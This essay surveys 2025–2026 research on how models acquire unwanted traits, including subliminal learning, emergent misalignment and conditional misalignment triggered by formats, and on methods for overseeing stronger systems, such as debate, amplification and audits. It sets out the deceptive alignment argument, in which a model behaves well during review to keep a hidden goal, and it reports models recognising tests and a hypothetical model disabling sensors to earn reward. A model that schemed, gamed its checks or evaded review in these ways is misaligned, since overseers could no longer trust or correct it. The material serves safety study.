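In 2026, researchers disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of it to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Telling the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers used to train the student, the student hardly picked up the trait. They found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on.

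In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also saw subliminal learning disappear when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. One student model, trained with its default opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it wasn't, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

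In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a different result with Pythia-160M, a very small model. The trait passed from teacher to student even when they trained every parameter with the plainest method of gradient descent. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common, and counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

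| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer doesn't require a shared model, but a shared model makes it much stronger. A supplier that generated its training data with an unrelated model would reduce this risk without removing it.

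Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, and in OLMo, a larger family, 5% to 36% did. At least part of the signal is therefore a statistic that a program could measure but no reader would notice. This contradicts an earlier finding, reported in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

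Ordinary text can carry traits between unrelated models more easily. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* distinguished links that exist in the world, such as the one between tweed and Britain, from links that exist only inside one model. Any model trained on the text could learn the first kind, and a well-informed reviewer might spot it, but nobody could spot the second kind by reading.

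It is also unclear how much of a trait the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that prefers owls from one that merely brings up owls more readily. That difference could matter a great deal if the trait is harmful.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The owl experiments show a trait passing unchanged from one model to another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training can also produce behaviour much worse than anything in the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

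A reviewer who understood security would have rejected that code, so the experiment partly shows the effect of mistaken approvals. But Betley's team also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, and found no broad misalignment when they tested it. Although the approved output was much the same in both cases, the model learned different behavior depending on what the request implied about the assistant answering it.

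A model can also become broadly misaligned from training data in which reviewers looking for harm would approve every example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became broadly misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes didn't.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in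 four large models, which fits a link with size. Such a link would concern a hospital buying a leading model. So would other work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, which found stronger effects from flawed medical data than from flawed code.

They also found that the misalignment came late. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided any measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. However, one of the models that were stopped early behaved like the fully trained version when given prompts that encouraged bad behaviour.

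*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon. A misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but this depended largely on the length of the replies. With lengths equalised, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. If something as trivial as length matters this much, a supplier can't easily predict what a model will learn from the approved examples.

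*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets out several explanations that researchers have proposed. Training may strengthen a bad character the model could already play, the model may infer an intent behind the examples, or the cause may lie in the training process. No one has yet shown which is right.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

None of these results requires the model to have a plan. *Deceptive alignment* is the hypothesis that a model could behave well in training because it has one. The argument runs as follows:

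1. Training happens to give the model a goal that its developer didn't intend.
2. The model understands that it is in training, and that training will change it if it misbehaves.
3. It therefore does what reviewers approve of, in order to keep its goal until it is in use.
4. Training reinforces whatever produced the approved outputs, including this reasoning.
5. Once training is over, the model no longer has that reason to behave well.

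Even perfect reviewers wouldn't help, because the model produces nothing during review that they should reject. This is an extreme case of the problem with the three methotrexate models, where good behaviour depends on a condition that holds during review but fails later.

The strongest reason for doubt is that several conditions must hold at once. The model needs a goal that extends beyond the current task, an accurate picture of its own training, and the ability to act on both before training has made it behave well for simpler reasons. A plain habit of writing safe plans would earn the same approval with less reasoning, so training might favour the habit. But a model that had already started to reason strategically might keep doing so, because training builds on what the model already does. In the discussion of Azarbal's experiment, one commenter called this dependence on the path of training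 one of the most important open questions.

Azarbal's result isn't an example of deceptive alignment because, as another commenter put it, the model learned a habit that did nothing to earn reward, whereas a deceptive model would behave well in order to earn it. The owl and insecure-code experiments don't show strategic behaviour either, but they do show that a model trained on approved outputs can still have an unwanted disposition, which the deceptive alignment hypothesis requires.

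A deceptive model would also have to distinguish review from ordinary use. Developers' system cards from 2026 report that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers can avoid the clues that a test setting gives by sampling live cases at random after the model has decided, but this can't replace the most dangerous tests, which a supplier has to run before release.

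### Changing the data or the instructions

One reply is to filter the text used in a model's main round of training, before fine-tuning. A model trained on less text about misbehaving machines might have less of a bad character for fine-tuning to bring out. Tice and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of this early data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on each of the four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

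*Inoculation prompting* reverses Azarbal's experiment. Her team used an instruction to produce the answers, then removed it for training. Tan and colleagues left the answers unchanged but trained the model with an added instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, and removed that instruction when the model was in use. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often still in capitals.

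Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already makes the unwanted trait likely, so training changes the model less. The same idea would explain Azarbal's result, where nothing in the prompt made talk of tests likely, so training had to change the model itself. It would also explain why training on insecure code for teaching purposes did so little damage.

A single line telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow tasks, including writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. Early evidence suggests that the method also reduces subliminal learning.

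However, the instruction has to describe the problem. A similar line about writing code, with no mention of errors, had no such effect. As Shi and colleagues note, both inoculation and filtering early data draw on human judgement, so the supplier still needs people who can recognise what is wrong. Tan and colleagues also found that some later instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the broad misbehaviour.

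### Testing on unfamiliar cases

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied how often a model that passes the usual tests still has this kind of hidden problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip.

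They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and asked each model the same questions in two ways.

| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | Answer formatted as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared under the code-like format even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Training a misaligned model afterwards on 10,000 good conversations didn't remove this misalignment. In inoculated models, too, an instruction similar in form to the one used in training could trigger misalignment, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but remained when the model trained on its own outputs or when the data included reasoning. All these methods reduced misbehaviour, and Dubiński and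 colleagues still consider them useful, but a clean result on standard questions doesn't show that they worked completely.

When the supplier tests the hospital's model on subjects far from medicine, it should therefore also put superficial features of the training data, such as the layout of a treatment plan, in some of the questions. Without those features, the model may behave well on every subject.

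Random testing would find such a problem slowly, as with other rare harms. If the model misbehaved on 22% of requests with the relevant feature, a tester who knew the feature would expect to see a bad answer within five tries. To give testers that chance, the supplier needs to keep its approved drafts and a record of which model wrote them and under what instructions.

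## Can people judge the work of systems that know more than they do?

People can't always judge a system's work from the output alone, even when they are cleverer than the system, because the system may have information about the output that they lack. Suppose a magazine trains a model to write essays, and an editor scores each one from 0 to 10 for originality. One essay contains three paragraphs copied from an obscure 1962 journal. The editor is a far better judge of prose than the model but has never seen the journal, and so gives the essay a 9.

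This editor approves copied and original essays equally often, so m = a in the odds formula for filtered fine-tuning, and no number of training rounds will reduce the copying. If the copied passages read better than the model's own, m is larger than a and copying becomes more common.

The difficulty of judging the work of systems that know more than their overseers is called the informed oversight problem. Taylor et al. (2016) listed it among eight open research topics and asked how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its performance accurately.

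### What the score has to achieve

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition formally. An agent A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and an overseer B gives it the score B(y). Training A on the score is as good as training it on the true value if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that nothing A knows would let it predict an error in the score:

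average of U(y) − B(y), given everything A knows, = 0 for every y that A could produce

A then expects the same output to score highest and to be best. The editor fails the condition because the writer knows that the copied essay will score about 9 but is worth much less.

The condition allows large errors, as long as the agent can't see them coming. Suppose a drug works in 70% of patients and neither the doctor nor the model can tell which. A doctor who scores every such plan at 0.7 is wrong about each patient, since the drug either works or doesn't, but the model can't exploit those errors. (Training can still reinforce a mistake that the agent merely stumbled on, as it did when the robot's hand came between the ball and the camera.)

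Even an overseer cleverer than the agent can fail to judge its work, because the agent may reach its output through thoughts the overseer never has. Arbital gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. Unlike a newspaper Sudoku, the puzzle has many solutions, and a partial grid is valuable only if it fits one of them. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the agent's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment is valuable.

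Here the agent can hand over the full grid, which takes a minute to check. In another of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no message hidden in the pixels, but cannot tell which pictures contain one. An agent could prove that a picture has a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. A commenter on the article draws this distinction and expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to bring out the negative ones.

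Treatment plans raise both difficulties. If a plan depends on a blood test, the model can cite the test and the doctor can look it up. But citations can't show that the plan accounts for everything important.

Arbital also considers letting the overseer see the agent's thinking along with its output. This works only if the overseer understands how the agent thinks. A language model's written reasoning is a partial substitute for direct access to its thinking. In the folded-cube case from the training of Opus 5, the model's guess was visible only in its private reasoning. But a model can reproduce a passage it memorised in training without mentioning the source in its written reasoning.

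### Approving only what one understands

A cautious hospital could tell its reviewers to refuse every plan whose merit they can't see. Christiano described the drawback of such a rule in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. Approval-directed agents have the same drawback, since they act only when the overseer would see the point.

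A strict version of this rule would have deprived medicine of useful treatments. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

A reviewer who can't follow a set of plans can't tell whether refusing them all would help or harm patients. If 90 of every 100 plans would keep a patient out of hospital and ten would put one in, refusing them all results in a net 80 extra hospital stays. If the proportions are reversed, refusing them all prevents a net 80 stays.

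The rule "approve what you understand" is also less safe than it sounds, because in practice reviewers approve what they think they understand. The editor felt no confusion about the copied essay, and any output might have consequences that the reviewer doesn't foresee.

Developers have a commercial reason not to be this cautious. Christiano thinks competition is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem, because anyone who goes slowly loses ground to those who don't. He adds that people would want the benefits quickly even without competition, and guesses that the problem might then be a third as large.

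### Waiting for the results

A reviewer who can't understand a treatment plan can still check whether patients recover. Doctors came to trust aspirin this way, and the same approach worked in the shopping assistant experiment, where ratings given after the result was known favoured the honest model.

A trial comparing the model's plan with the usual treatment needs a lot of patients. Suppose the usual treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and the model's plan seriously harms 2%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The supplier would probably release another version of the model before the trial finished.

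The main objection applies to systems that can affect what the reviewer observes. Suppose a company trains a model to protect its network and rewards it for every month without a detected attack. The model can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the sensors. If the reviewer doesn't know which it did, the model again has relevant knowledge that the reviewer lacks, and the score doesn't meet Arbital's condition.

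### Asking another model for the flaws

A second model can read the draft and list its faults for the reviewer to check. This helps when it is easier to show that a draft is bad than that it is good. If the listed fault is that a treatment plan ignores a poor kidney result, the doctor reviewing it only has to look up one number. A copy of the model that wrote the draft is a good critic because it probably has most of the same knowledge.

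*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that in early experiments by Saunders and others, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. It also cites a fact-checking study by Si and others, in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept answers that were convincing but wrong.

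The main weakness is how a developer would train the critic. If the developer rewards the critic whenever the reviewer accepts a criticism, the critic can earn a reward by inventing a plausible fault. Someone must then judge the criticism without knowing any more than before.

Showing the reviewer several possible answers can also expose a mistake. Shi and colleagues tried this in their study of human-AI complementarity, the hope that people and models make different mistakes and can correct each other's. The raters' tasks, drawn from eight datasets, included judging whether a statement about a culture was true, a model was lying, an agent was secretly sabotaging its task, or a reply treated groups fairly.

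In one condition, the raters saw the three answers that Claude Sonnet ranked highest, each with a short reason. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that nothing favoured its first choice. Committee accuracy hardly changed overall (61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help), but it rose by more than 30 points on the fairness questions and fell by 26.3 points on a set of factual ones, where the model had no access to web search.

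The raters rarely found the right answer when the model had ranked it second or third. Among those who picked one of the three candidates, 11% chose the correct one in the test about lying, and 16% did in a test based on emotional conversations. The raters couldn't see the ranking, so they presumably found the reasons given for the wrong answer more convincing than the reasons for the right one.

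### Splitting the question

Christiano's scheme, *iterated amplification*, tries to keep the reviewer ahead of the model throughout training. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, it works like this:

1. At the start, the model is weak, and a person can judge its work unaided.
2. Once the model is about as capable as a person, that person uses several copies of it as assistants.
3. The person and the copies together oversee the next stage of training.
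4. The improved model supplies the next set of assistants, and the process repeats.

For a treatment plan, a doctor might ask one copy of the model whether the dose suits the patient's kidneys, another whether any two drugs interact, and a third whether the notes mention an earlier reaction. Together, the doctor and the copies can answer a harder question than any of them could alone. Christiano therefore hopes that the overseer will always be smarter than the model in training, and that each stage will preserve the good intentions of the one before. By the end, copies of the model oversee their successor with very little help from the person.

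If a mistake in any part spoils the whole answer, a team that gets each part right 98% of the time answers a 30-part question correctly only 55% of the time. Early experiments with people were also discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite one from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

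The second method Shi and colleagues tested is a recent variation on this idea. Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined the answers into a draft for the rater to check. Overall committee accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%. But in the test about cultures, the model filled in 96% of the small tasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were again mostly checking the model's answers, in smaller pieces.

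Some knowledge may be impossible to break into parts that people can check separately. A model trained on millions of patient records might associate a slight pattern in blood tests with a bad reaction to a drug. The model's output can include this association, but there may be no series of simpler questions that would let a doctor confirm it.

### Checks with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues ask when a series of small checks gives a person good reason to accept a claim they couldn't have worked out themselves. In their setup, a reviewer chooses what to check, and the model supplies the requested details. Each check that passes adds evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The reviewer rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

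The method depends on how likely one check is to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 40 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check finds the fault with probability 1/40. After 40 random checks, the organiser still has a 36% chance of having missed it, so it would be better to check each requirement in turn.

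In other problems, an error affects many of the results computed from it, so a reviewer can catch it by checking a few of those results. Suppose a model gives C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B. The reviewer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time, whether the error was accidental or deliberate. A wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column.

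More checks aren't always better when a person does them. Suppose the reviewer does each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake makes a true claim fail. A true claim then passes five checks 90% of the time, but 50 checks only 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks keep both kinds of error, rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, within set limits. In one example, which uses assumed values for how hard each step is for a person, five small checks of a multiplication meet the limits, but doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not.

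The tests used only models as reviewers. On two sets of very hard exam questions, answers left unchanged after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The approach also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known probability that a check will expose it if it's false. Nobody can supply that probability for a treatment plan, particularly when the fault is an omission.

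### Setting two models against each other

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. For example, one copy of a model might defend a treatment plan while another attacks it. If the plan ignores a kidney result, the attacker has a reason to point this out, so the person hears the case against the plan as well as the case for it. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

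Before 2025, researchers mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Ordinary review of a model's draft resembles consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

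*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a newer test with human judges, recorded what the judges believed before the debate so that answers they already knew wouldn't count in the method's favour. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Judges who were very confident after the debate were more reliable, and those who had started with little confidence gained more.

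This is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related subjects, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference has a p-value of 1.0, so it doesn't statistically support the claim.

Models were less consistent judges than humans. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A developer who replaced the human judge with a model to save money would therefore need to test that model first.

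Debate also has mathematical guarantees. Zhang and colleagues point out that these count whatever the person judges correct as correct, and ensure only that a program needs few of the person's judgements to catch a false claim. They don't protect against a judge who is wrong. If the attacker's best argument rests on a pattern in millions of records, the judge has to trust one side without checking, and the outcome depends on which side is more persuasive.

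### How wide a gap can oversight bridge?

"Scalable oversight" usually refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard.

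They had many models play against one another in both roles and recorded how often each Guard won. From these results they gave every model two ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use, one for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

| Houdini's lead in rating | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
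| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at the game itself. Engels and colleagues related them to a general rating of each model's broad competence, using a curve that starts flat, rises in a straight line and goes flat again. The flat parts mean that very weak models are all equally bad at a game, and that beyond some level more general competence doesn't help. A model that leads by 400 points in general competence may therefore lead by more or less than that in a particular game.

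The four games were Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), debate, spotting a backdoor in computer code, and wargames. Engels and colleagues also studied *nested* oversight, where each model oversees a slightly stronger one, as in Christiano's scheme. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of these games at a fixed gap in strength, but that success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

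A simplified calculation shows why the choice of game matters for a nested chain. Suppose the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini. A Guard 400 points behind then wins 9% of the time. Putting a model halfway between them raises the chance at each step to 24%, but both steps must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the rules give the Guard a head start worth 400 points. A Guard 400 points behind then wins 50% of the time in one step and 58% in two. With four steps, the figure drops to 52% because there are more chances to fail. A chain therefore helps only if the method favours the overseer, and even then adding steps eventually lowers the success rate.

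These games leave out several features of real review. The Guards were models, so the results don't show how well people would do. Each game also ends with a known winner, whereas a hospital may never learn that a harmful plan got past its doctors. And a rating reduces ability to one number, but even a highly rated overseer can fail because it lacks a single fact, such as which picture of a cat contains a message.

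### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong* training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will do better than those labels. The method doesn't try to improve the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues cite Burns and others (2024), who used a weaker model as the supervisor.

Whether this should work depends on whether the mistakes in the labels are random or consistent. If doctors get 20% of labels wrong at random, the right label is still the more common one for any kind of plan, so a model that always gives the most likely label can be right nearly every time.

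If the doctors consistently miss a certain harm, however, the strong model can learn to repeat their mistake. Predicting what doctors will sign then fits the labels better than predicting what is safe, and a more capable model is better at working out when doctors go wrong. Experiments with a weak model as the teacher can't show how people's mistakes are distributed, but the evidence on automation bias and misled raters suggests that many of these mistakes are consistent.

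### Choosing between the person and the model

A hospital could also collect both judgements and decide case by case which to use. Shi and colleagues found that unaided committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

Nobody has such a guide, so the researchers tested rules that a real system could follow. One rule takes the answer given with more confidence, and another asks the person only when the model is unsure. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

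Confidence was a weak signal of correctness. When one of Sonnet's correct answers was compared with an incorrect one, its stated confidence was higher for the correct answer about 73% of the time. The same figure for agreement within the human committees was 64%, and chance would give 50%. A rule that used the model's confidence to decide which answers people review would withhold the cases that matter most for safety, in which the model is confident and wrong.

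### When does an explanation inform?

Most of these aids show the reviewer a model's words, so it matters how easily those words change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, received £30 an hour to research them (about eight hours on average) and earned bonuses for their conversations.

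The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points more than a control condition did. AI moved them by a further 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The questions were about policy and had no agreed right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone was misled, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But a hospital shouldn't assume that its reviewers could resist a well-argued bad plan just because they are used to arguing with colleagues.

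An explanation informs reviewers if it makes them more likely to accept true claims and less likely to accept false ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it only wins their approval. Shi and colleagues' results look more like the second case. Assisted committees gave answers closer to the model's than unaided committees did, whether the model was right or wrong. They were 7.3 or 11.5 points more accurate when it was right, depending on the method, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes.

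Explanations can make a reviewer more accurate overall while making the training data worse. Suppose 10% of plans are harmful, and a doctor approves 80% of the good plans and 20% of the harmful ones. With an explanation beside each plan, the doctor approves 95% of the good ones and 40% of the harmful ones. The doctor's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91.5%, but a larger share of the approved plans the model learns from is harmful. The ratio of the two approval rates, m/a, which multiplies the odds of harm in each round of training, rises from 0.25 to 0.42.

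A supplier can test whether reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones by attaching equally polished explanations to plans it knows to be good or bad, then counting approvals of each. It can also change what the explanations contain. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and others (2026), who found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. For example, a link to the patient's kidney result lets the doctor check it instead of relying on a confident paragraph saying that the kidneys are fine.

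### What laboratories use, and what they could audit

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. This seems true of debate or recursive splitting with a person as the judge. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are in production, but they replace a person's approval and don't help people judge work beyond their own understanding.

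The claim depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Shi and colleagues include Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs by written principles, and Anthropic has long said that it trains Claude this way. Some companies may also use other methods without publishing them.

The paper argues that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It therefore proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research still understand it. An independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to a system and studies the records without telling the team. The team then explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defense.

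Team members may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, and the auditor looks for signs that the team understood the work when it approved it. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on that work until the team can explain it. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. Individuals are not disciplined, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

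Because auditors can examine only a sample, the paper calculates how many audits would find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures assume that auditors choose work at random and that failures are unrelated. They suit a general loss of understanding, the danger the paper addresses, better than a rare lapse. If only 1% of the work would fail, auditors would need 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

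OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators the internal access that such audits would require, but the audits are still only a proposal. The paper reports no trial of whether they improve understanding or prevent harm. It cites an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

A hospital could run a small version of the paper's audit by picking signed plans at random and asking the doctor to explain, without the model's help, why the dose suits the patient. This would expose doctors who had stopped reading the plans, but not a fact that only the model knows. In the paper, staff aren't expected to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can, so a team could pass the audit and still approve the copied essay.
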